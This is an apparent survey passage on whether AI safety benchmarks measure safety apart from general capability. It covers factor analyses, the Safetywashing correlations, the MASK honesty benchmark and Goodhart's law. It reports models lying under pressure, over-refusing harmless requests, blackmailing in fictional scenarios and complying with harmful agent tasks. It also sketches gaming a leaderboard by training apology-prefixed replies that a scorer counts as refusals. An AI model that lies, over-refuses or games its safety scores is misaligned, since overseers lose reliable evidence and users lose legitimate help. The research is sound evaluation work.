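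The study's most practical result is that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, which cuts the cost of running those benchmarks by 97% to 99%. Ten random items would cost the same to run, but choosing them with item response theory gave 18% to 34% less error. This advantage shrank as the number of items grew, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

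A laboratory could use such a short test to check every version of a model during training. The test would still have any faults that the full benchmark has, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that reproducing a benchmark's score with a shorter test doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

### Auditing benchmarks question by question

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, infers several traits from models' results on individual questions. Ai2 used results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite, but Ai2 didn't give the software these labels. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and both appeared again each time Ai2 repeated it.

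Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning much more closely than safety. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* page, the test asks each question about people from different social groups twice, once with too little context to answer it and once with enough. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber. A model might fail because it assumes that old people can't use phones, but it might also lose track of who did what. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether the cause is prejudice or poor reading, and can't tell from a low score alone.

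WildJailbreak contains both harmful jailbreak prompts and benign prompts that test whether a model refuses too often. Scores on the harmful prompts correlate with the safety dimension and scores on the benign ones with reasoning, so the overall average mixes the two. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions are much less related to safety than its other questions. This fits what Stewart and colleagues found with different models, and the agreement is better evidence than either analysis alone.

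The two dimensions themselves are less of a discovery, since anyone who mixes six reasoning benchmarks with ten safety benchmarks should expect to get reasoning and safety back. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who included only safety benchmarks, found at least two dimensions within what Ai2 treats as one. The studies also differ on excessive refusal, which looks like extreme strictness on OR-Bench-Hard and more like a failure of reasoning on WildJailbreak's benign prompts. Both interpretations could be right, since the prompts differ, but a developer would need to fix the two problems differently.

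### Separating traits from size

Unlike human test-takers, language models vary enormously in size, and larger models do better at almost everything. A sample of models from tiny to huge will therefore show positive correlations between nearly all tests, and a "general ability" factor found through factor analysis may mostly reflect size.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to separate the two. Kearns took 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and used their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared.

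The thesis proposes a *structured capabilities model*, in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

$$f_k = w_k \log n + u_k \qquad\qquad x_i = \sum_k L_{ik} f_k + e_i$$

Here $n$ is the model's number of parameters, $f_k$ is its level of capability $k$, and $u_k$ is the part of that capability that size doesn't explain. $x_i$ is the score on task $i$, $L_{ik}$ are the loadings, and $e_i$ is error specific to the task, such as confusing instructions. Kearns first transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory, with a floor for lucky guesses.

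With this model the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors take 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns's thesis also reports a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and the split is almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to explain nearly all of the change. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but size accounted for less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor, so calling that factor a proxy for size overstates the connection.

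Kearns tested the model by hiding each task in turn and predicting the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that doesn't account for task-specific error. The difference isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Kearns makes a good argument for including both size and measurement error, but there is only weak evidence so far that this improves predictions. The thesis doesn't cover any safety tasks.

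### From a factor to a construct

Suppose a factor analysis is sound and a company's model scores high on "refusal strictness". For several reasons, the company could still be wrong to infer that strictness is a property of the model, like its size.

A person, or lately another model, names the factors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a factor analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. GPT-5 read the 100 items most strongly associated with each of four factors and suggested labels, which the researchers then revised. One factor was labeled "formal, quantitative, multi-step modeling". To check this label, they confirmed that scores on its items correlate with scores on GPQA and on Olympiad mathematics, and they treat the result as descriptive. Such a check matters more than the label, because it is easy to find a plausible label for almost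 any list of items.

The same paper gives an example in which a label would have been badly wrong. One task in bAbI, an old reasoning benchmark, tests simple deduction. For example, if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? About 1,000 items fell into three clusters. The answer was always "sheep" in one, nearly always "wolf" in another, and nearly always "mouse" or "cat" in the third. Much of the difference between models came from which animals they tended to name. An analyst who saw only the clusters might have labeled them as three kinds of deduction.

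Different theories can also fit the same data exactly, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains. Suppose two coding tests correlate at 0.64, two mathematics tests do too, and each coding test correlates with each mathematics test at 0.32. One explanation is that coding and mathematics are separate abilities that correlate at 0.5, and each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own ability. Another is that a general ability affects all four tests, with separate coding and mathematics skills on top, and every loading is about 0.57. Both theories predict the same correlations, so researchers can't choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind. They would have to intervene, for example by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring the effect on its coding.

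The factors also depend on the sample of models. According to Kearns, a study of 29 models found three factors, labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, while a study of 591 models found a single "artificial general ability" that explained most of the variance. (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the study of 56 benchmarks, also reports a general component.) The researchers in the 591-model study first tried to group the tests by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. This counts against Freiesleben's suggestion that researchers use that theory as a starting point.

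Models aren't independent test-takers drawn from a large population. Companies release families of closely related models and may hold back the ones that test badly. Alibaba alone supplied 36 of the 192 models in the safety study. With so few models, estimates for individual items can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%, which is still a considerable loss.

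When a model works as an agent, it runs inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and handles its errors. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that the model's estimated ability then partly reflects the scaffold.

A factor may not outlast the training methods that produced it. Refusal strictness is a single factor because models that refuse more harmful requests have so far also refused more harmless ones. If developers learn to train models that refuse requests for nerve gas but still help gardeners with pesticides, the two kinds of refusal will no longer be correlated and the factor will split. Difficulties estimated on last year's models would then be misleading when applied to new ones. People who test humans routinely check whether an item works differently for different groups, but *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes systematic checks of this kind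 across model families as still nascent.

The estimated distances between models may change even when their order is stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates each model's quality from benchmark scores to track the price of AI at constant quality. It finds that prices fell by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, each year. Leaving out the benchmarks with suspected contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the estimated annual price decline by 0.49 log points. Someone who only wants a ranking could ignore this difference, but it matters when the scale is used to measure the speed of progress.

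### The argument for releasing item-level data

Supporters of the latent-trait view can accept most of these criticisms and reply that researchers found the faults by looking at individual items. The average score on the bAbI task does not show that the answers depend on animals, and a total for WildJailbreak does not show that its two halves behave differently. An analyst may still choose a bad name for a factor, but anyone with the data can read the items, try a different number of factors, or leave out one company's models and see what changes.

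Item statistics also help with routine benchmark maintenance by suggesting which questions to check for errors. *Fantastic Bugs* points out that checking all 14,000 MMLU questions by hand would be prohibitively expensive, and that grading errors are even more expensive to find because reviewers have to read the models' answers. In an analysis of 66 models on 567 MMLU questions, success on one question correlated at 0.84 with success on the rest of the test. For other questions the correlation was near zero or negative, and a reviewer could start with those.

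*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* therefore calls for evaluators to publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score whenever this is legal and ethical. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Evaluators already generate this data every time they run a benchmark, but they usually discard it after calculating the average.

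One objection is that published items will end up in training data. The paper replies that developers can filter out items they know about, and that outsiders can look for contamination more easily when they have the responses. It also accepts delaying release, holding out items, and limiting access to verified researchers. These restrictions seem more reliable than filtering, which depends on the developer's goodwill. The paper concedes that formatting and checking the data takes work, and that building and maintaining a shared archive requires sustained community effort.

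Releasing safety test results in full is also difficult because some of the replies in which models complied might contain usable instructions for causing harm. Verified access would help here too. Publishing only the pass marks would be safer, but then nobody outside the company could find the 16 replies that its scorer mistook for refusals.

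## Whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability

Ai2's analysis placed BBQ, a test of social bias, closer to reasoning than to safety. Other safety benchmarks could have the same problem, because models that know more and reason better do well on nearly every test. If a company's new model scores higher on truthfulness, the company may have made it more truthful or only better informed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how much safety scores rise with general capability. The title is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

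### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues started with 26 chat models and twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. They then looked for the weighted sum of the twelve on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. The capability score of model $i$ is

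$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j^2 = 1$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. When all the benchmarks rank models in a similar order, the weights come out roughly equal and the result is close to a plain average. With equal weights, a model one standard deviation above the mean on all twelve would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored −7.56. This single number captured 71% of the variation in the models' results.

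Ren and colleagues then compared the capability scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other. They counted correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.82. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, in line with the averages of 0.56 and 0.73 that Kearns reports from two earlier studies.

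| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising models on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, enough context to answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
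| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, too little context to answer | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were strongly correlated with general capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model. Treating them as a separate measure of safety is an example of what psychologists call the *jangle fallacy*, the belief that two things differ because they have different names.

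ETHICS and the sycophancy test both come under machine ethics, yet they fall at opposite ends of the table. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while the sycophancy test measures how the model behaves. But they warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring the correlation with capability. For example, typo and paraphrase tests and jailbreak tests all measure resistance to attack, and they can sound equally remote from capability. Yet scores on the typo and paraphrase tests correlated with capability, while scores on the jailbreak tests did not.

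WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model counts as safer if it gets them wrong. Better-informed models are therefore bound to do worse, and the benchmark's correlation with general capability is −0.89. Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, since no company can improve its score by making a model more capable. But if the question is whether WMDP measures anything apart from capability, this correlation is as worrying as one of 0.89 would be, because in both cases the models' general capability is enough to predict most of their order.

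The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1 - a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

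Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $a_c$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A strong model that is right 90% of the time but gives every answer 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it has a better (lower) Brier score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models on MMLU, rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for rankings by calibration error alone.

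TruthfulQA's correlation with general capability also depends on how answers are scored. The correlation of 0.81 is for multiple choice. When models wrote out their answers, it was 0.33 if a judge checked only whether the answers were true, and 0.73 if they also had to be informative. A model that declines to comment says nothing false, so it can score well on truth alone without knowing the answers.

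Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Comparing each safety benchmark with general capability does not show whether safety benchmarks agree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which Meera Desai and ten colleagues released in September 2026, covers both questions. The ten include Wallach and Jacobs, who argued for defining concepts before building tests.

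Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped four as saturated and another four because the rankings depended on whether models answered in the expected format. In bAbI, for instance, the instructions specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. Desai and colleagues labelled each of the remaining 48 benchmarks based on its designers' description. Four labels were for capability, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven for safety, such as refusal, bias and privacy.

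They adapted the *multi-trait multi-method matrix*, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate every result with every other. Tests of the same trait should agree even when their methods differ, and they should agree more than tests that share only a method. The invented figures below show two possible results for refusal and reasoning.

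| Pair of tests | If the trait matters most | If the method matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by multiple choice, refusal by written reply | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Refusal by multiple choice, reasoning by multiple choice | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Refusal by multiple choice, reasoning by written reply | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last column, anyone who looked only at multiple-choice tests would conclude that refusal and reasoning were nearly the same thing.

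The full design needs every trait tested by every method. Existing benchmarks don't cover every combination, so Desai and colleagues compared average correlations among the pairs of benchmarks they had. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but the average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection (recognising unsafe text), many pairs had correlations near or below zero. This fits what Khan and Hadfield-Menell found for privacy.

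Capability benchmarks failed the other half of the test, because a reasoning benchmark agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. At least in these rankings, the two labels don't correspond to separate abilities. Summarisation was the only category distinct from the others.

Desai and colleagues also report that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks. The average difference in absolute correlation is only 0.04, so this is only weak support for *Safetywashing*. The finding that these benchmarks have little in common with one another is more secure.

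The averages could hide patterns in the individual answers, so Desai and colleagues also hid a fifth of the results from pairs of benchmarks and used item response models to predict the hidden results. One version gave each AI model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate trait for each. They compared the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Separate traits raised the AUC by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label. For an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, the gain was also 0.012, so the result was similar to that for two capability benchmarks.

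The evidence was clearer for refusal and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests). Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, and OR-Bench's over-refusal scores were much closer to other over-refusal scores than to any kind of capability. Modelling separate traits also improved prediction most for this pair, by 0.062. This gain is hard to interpret because a single-trait model of this kind can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to avoid this problem. If they didn't also reverse over-refusal, the gain may reflect one trait with opposite effects on the two scores, which would fit the strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. In either case, refusal benchmarks measure something that reasoning and knowledge don't explain.

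### Answer format and concept

Desai and colleagues then asked what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they regressed the correlation between each pair on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared an answer format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that must match a key, and free text judged by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced format to whether a language model judged the answers, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

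These figures probably overstate the importance of format. A language model judged nine of the ten refusal scores and none of the reasoning or comprehension scores, so the scores judged by a language model are nearly the same set as the refusal scores. With so few exceptions, a regression can't cleanly separate the effect of format from the effect of concept. Reasoning and comprehension scores also rank models similarly, so treating them as two concepts makes concept appear to matter less.

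The one exception among the refusal scores is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, which tests safety in several formats. This version ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written replies. It correlated at about 0.5 with a law school admission test and with a set of artificial reasoning problems. A model that picks the safe option from a list may recognise a good answer but still write a bad one when a user asks. The evidence is mixed, however, because the item-level analysis favoured separate traits for the refusal test and the two reasoning tests.

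Benchmark design also mattered among tests of bias. Scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. If gender bias is a single property, BBQ's gender score should instead agree more with gender scores from other benchmarks than with BBQ's own race score.

The main results don't depend on old models. Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024 and repeated nine of their analyses on each half. Eight results held in both halves. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among the newer models (0.38 compared with 0.21). In the ninth analysis, OR-Bench still appeared to measure over-refusal, but half the sample was too small to rule out chance.

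### How poor reasoning can pass for bias

One BBQ item reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the correct choice is "not answerable". A model may choose John because it assumes that men are stronger, or because it fails to notice that the passage doesn't give an answer.

Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 such items right. One gives the stereotyped answer in all 30 of its mistakes, and the other splits its mistakes evenly between the stereotyped answer and its opposite. Their accuracy is the same, but only the first has a consistent bias that would harm people. BBQ also has a bias score that accounts for the direction of errors, but developers usually report accuracy. In Desai and colleagues' survey of recent releases, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and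 one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

Desai and colleagues compared BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks. Ignoring signs, its average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), a modest difference. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any test that requires careful reading would correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks.

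Desai and colleagues' result may also depend more on one half of BBQ than the other. They averaged accuracy on questions with too little context and questions with enough. In the 2024 data from Ren and colleagues, chat models' scores correlated with capability at 0.77 on questions with enough context and −0.37 on questions with too little. The question about Maria and John, which gives too little context, shows how bad reasoning could lower a bias score, but questions with enough context may account for most of the overlap with reasoning. Reporting the halves separately would help to settle this and would require no extra testing.

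Capability can also make a model look more biased. In DecodingTrust's fairness test, models predict whether a person earns over $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and they score lower if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequalities may produce larger differences. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this test correlate negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and that this correlation is stronger by 0.14 than the test's correlation with bias benchmarks. Whether it is unfair to use real income inequalities in these predictions depends on the definition of fairness, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

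### What the correlations can and can't establish

Two properties can rise together without being the same, as height and weight do. Even if a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, individual models can score higher or lower than their capability predicts, and those differences may be what a buyer needs to know.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for agents, including AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3.3 70B come from the same developer, are the same size, and scored 47% and 50% on GPQA. Their safety scores on AgentHarm were 0.78 and 0.39. AgentHarm's base set has only 44 tasks and each model ran once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise, and general capability doesn't explain it.

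Wang and colleagues also removed the part of each ranking that MMLU and GPQA scores could predict, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm still correlated with a separate jailbreak test, at 0.72 across 19 models. This is evidence that something other than knowledge makes some models more likely than others to comply with harmful requests. It doesn't point to a general safety trait, because the interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests concern such compliance.

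Their results also show that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that were safer on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of agents' actions. The correlation of −0.64 suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

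R-Judge also shows how much the choice of metric affects the link with capability. Its headline metric, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of safe records that models correctly identified as safe correlated with it at only 0.16. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of

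$$\frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} = 0.690$$

which beats five of the 21 real models. "R-Judge measures capability" is therefore too vague to be true or false until someone specifies the metric.

Alternatively, models may actually become safer as they become more capable. An agent that misreads "delete the old drafts" may delete the wrong folder, so one that reads instructions better will do less damage. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that models better at following instructions generally acted more safely, even after excluding attempts that simply failed. Ren and colleagues accept that a safety property can improve with scale, and in that case they advise researchers to work on something else, since the property will probably improve anyway.

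The trend is far from universal. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. Whether safety improves with capability seems to differ between accidents, misuse and deliberate misbehaviour.

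A weak model can also look safe because it can't finish anything. An agent that can't find the payment button won't send money to a fraudster, but that doesn't show good judgement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) addresses this for agents that operate phones by reporting a conditional safety score meant to separate safe choices from inability. The score's correlation with general capability was only 0.24, but with eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

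Weak agreement between safety benchmarks is just as easy to over-interpret. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that needn't correlate with one another. That is no reason to reject the score, because doctors don't assume that one hidden trait causes all five. If harmlessness is also a set of separate behaviours, the correlation between two tests of it isn't evidence for or against either one.

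### MASK and the attempt to separate honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA scores rose with general capability because a model can't give a true answer that it doesn't know. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *The MASK Benchmark* by testing whether models contradict their own beliefs. Several of these researchers, including Ren, had also worked on *Safetywashing*.

They define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to accept. An honest model can be wrong, and a well-informed model can lie. MASK has 1,500 examples, each built round a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

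1. The model gets a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false, for example while writing publicity for a client. It also gets neutral questions about the same claim, asked three times, with two further indirect questions if the claim is a yes-or-no matter.
2. A language model works out which answer each reply commits to. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
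3. A program compares the replies. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, the model lied. If the belief contradicts the facts, the model was inaccurate.

No model in MASK's main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. In the remaining cases, the models answered honestly, evaded the question or lacked a belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. *Safetywashing* reported a corresponding correlation of 0.83 for TruthfulQA. MASK therefore separated honesty from factual knowledge, and showed that a better-informed model can lie more.

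But the negative correlation may partly come from the scoring. The honesty score is one minus the share of all examples in which the model lies, so a model can't lower its score on claims where it has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model has firm beliefs about 50 claims out of 100 and a large one about 90, and each lies on 40% of the claims where it has a belief. The small model lies 20 times and scores 80%. The large one lies 36 times and scores 64%, although it is no more inclined to lie. Ren and colleagues report that larger models do have consistent beliefs more often. Dividing by the number of claims on which a model has a belief would remove this effect, as Ren and colleagues do in a later analysis of models' values.

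Changing a model's behaviour gives better evidence that MASK measures something apart from capability. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%, though it didn't make them more knowledgeable. Ren and colleagues also had people label 150 examples, and the automatic results agreed with those labels 86% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's results in 84% of clear cases.

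It is harder to establish whether contradicting a belief amounts to dishonesty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent whose President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse before assuring the President that all was well. MASK would count this as a lie, but an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience. MASK was designed to avoid obvious role-play, but when Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered that they were implausible.

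A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had difficulty convincing it otherwise. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, it contradicts what it would say in a neutral setting, but it may not be lying. MASK excludes prompts that offer new evidence about a claim, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

These objections matter most for detecting a model that secretly plans to deceive its developers. They matter less for the MASK prompts that ask for disinformation or invented statistics, because a false press release misleads its readers even if the model thought it was writing fiction. A MASK score is good evidence of whether a model will write things it would otherwise deny, but much weaker evidence of its intentions.

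### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could build the complete grid that Desai and colleagues lacked by turning the same 200 harmful requests into multiple-choice questions, requests for a written reply, and tasks for an agent, and putting reasoning and bias tests into the same three formats. They could score every written reply both with a language model and by hand. If refusal tests still agreed with each other across formats more than with reasoning tests in the same format, the case that refusal is a property of its own would be much stronger.

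Comparing models of equal ability would also help. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, reports safety results alongside performance on "capability-twin" tasks. Qwen3.7-Max beats Qwen3.8-27B on several ordinary benchmarks and does about as well on the twins, yet attacks on Qwen3.7-Max succeeded substantially more often. The software that ran the agents changed the results, especially for stronger models, so researchers would have to hold the software constant too.

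Training experiments of the kind Borsboom's definition calls for could go further. If training a model only on mathematics improved its score on a bias benchmark, for example, the benchmark would be at least partly a test of reasoning. To show that the scores matter outside the laboratory, researchers would still need to check whether safety scores predict harmful behaviour in use better than capability scores do on their own. The correlation studies compare benchmarks with each other, and Wang and colleagues describe their outside measures as stand-ins for real harm.

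Whether to adjust for capability depends on what someone wants to claim. A laboratory that says its new safety method works should show an improvement beyond what a more capable model would have achieved anyway. A hospital choosing a chatbot has no reason to adjust, because patients benefit from fewer dangerous answers even if the improvement comes from the model knowing more medicine. The claim-first view handles both cases better than the others because it doesn't require a single answer to whether a benchmark measures safety.

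The evidence also supports the concept-first view's criticism of labels. When two bias benchmarks disagreed, Desai and colleagues often couldn't tell whether one was faulty or their designers meant different things by bias, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The latent-trait view supplied the methods that exposed this problem, but the role of answer format is a reason to distrust any factor whose tests all share a scorer. The ranking view is the weakest of the three on safety. It works well for capability, where most benchmarks rank models similarly, but a buyer who ranks models by "bias" or "refusal" may get a different winner from another benchmark with the same name.

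## Whether a score keeps its meaning once it is a target

Suppose models that score higher on the company's refusal test currently give fewer harmful answers in use. The company then requires a score of 99% for release. Its engineers now have a reason to raise the score in any way they can, including ways that don't reduce the number of harmful answers. A strong correlation between scores and harmful answers among last year's models can't rule this out, because nobody was trying to reach 99% then.

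The economist Charles Goodhart noticed something similar in monetary policy as an adviser at the Bank of England. British officials had relied on a stable link between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but the link broke down when they used it to steer the economy. In 1975, Goodhart remarked, half as a joke, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version leaves out Goodhart's "tend to", but that qualification matters for benchmarks because they often lose only part of their meaning.

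### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that pursuing a measure can make it a worse guide to what people care about.

- *Regressional*: a high score reflects both quality and luck, so anyone who picks the top scorer picks some luck as well. If a laboratory tests 30 versions of a model and keeps the best, that version will probably do a little worse on a new test.
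- *Extremal*: the measure tracks quality over the usual range of scores but not beyond it. People may prefer the more thorough of two ordinary answers, but a model that gets ever more reward for thoroughness will eventually write answers that nobody wants to read.
- *Causal*: the score and the quality share a cause, and someone raises the score without touching the cause. Models that have learned a lot of mathematics do well on both GSM8K and algebra homework. Drilling a model on short word problems may improve only its GSM8K score.
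- *Adversarial*: someone with a different aim exploits the measure. A developer that wants a good place on a safety leaderboard could train its model to open every reply with the apology that the scorer mistakes for a refusal.

*EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring the mechanism of a failure from its symptom. If a model does worse on fresh items, its original score may have been lucky, its developer may have trained it on the old format, or the new items may be harder. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Retesting the model corrects for luck, but it doesn't fix a scorer that mistakes apologies for refusals.

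### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose a model's score $S$ is the sum of its true quality $Q$ and an independent error $E$. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero. The expected quality of a model that scored $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a laboratory that chooses a model for its score of 3 should expect a quality of 1.5. The other 1.5 is luck. Psychologists call this fraction the reliability of the test. With a reliability of 0.9, the same model would have an expected quality of 2.7.

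This failure is mild. The chosen model is still much better than average, and a higher score still means higher expected quality, so the failure doesn't affect someone who only wants to rank the models.

The loss is greater if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1 for 99 models in 100. For the remaining one, the error has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because the answers leaked into its training data. This is a crude approximation of a heavy tail, but it is enough to distort the ranking.

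| Score | Expected quality, ordinary errors only | Expected quality, with rare huge errors | Chance that the score includes a huge-error draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.48 | 1% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.87 | 7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.53 | 39% |
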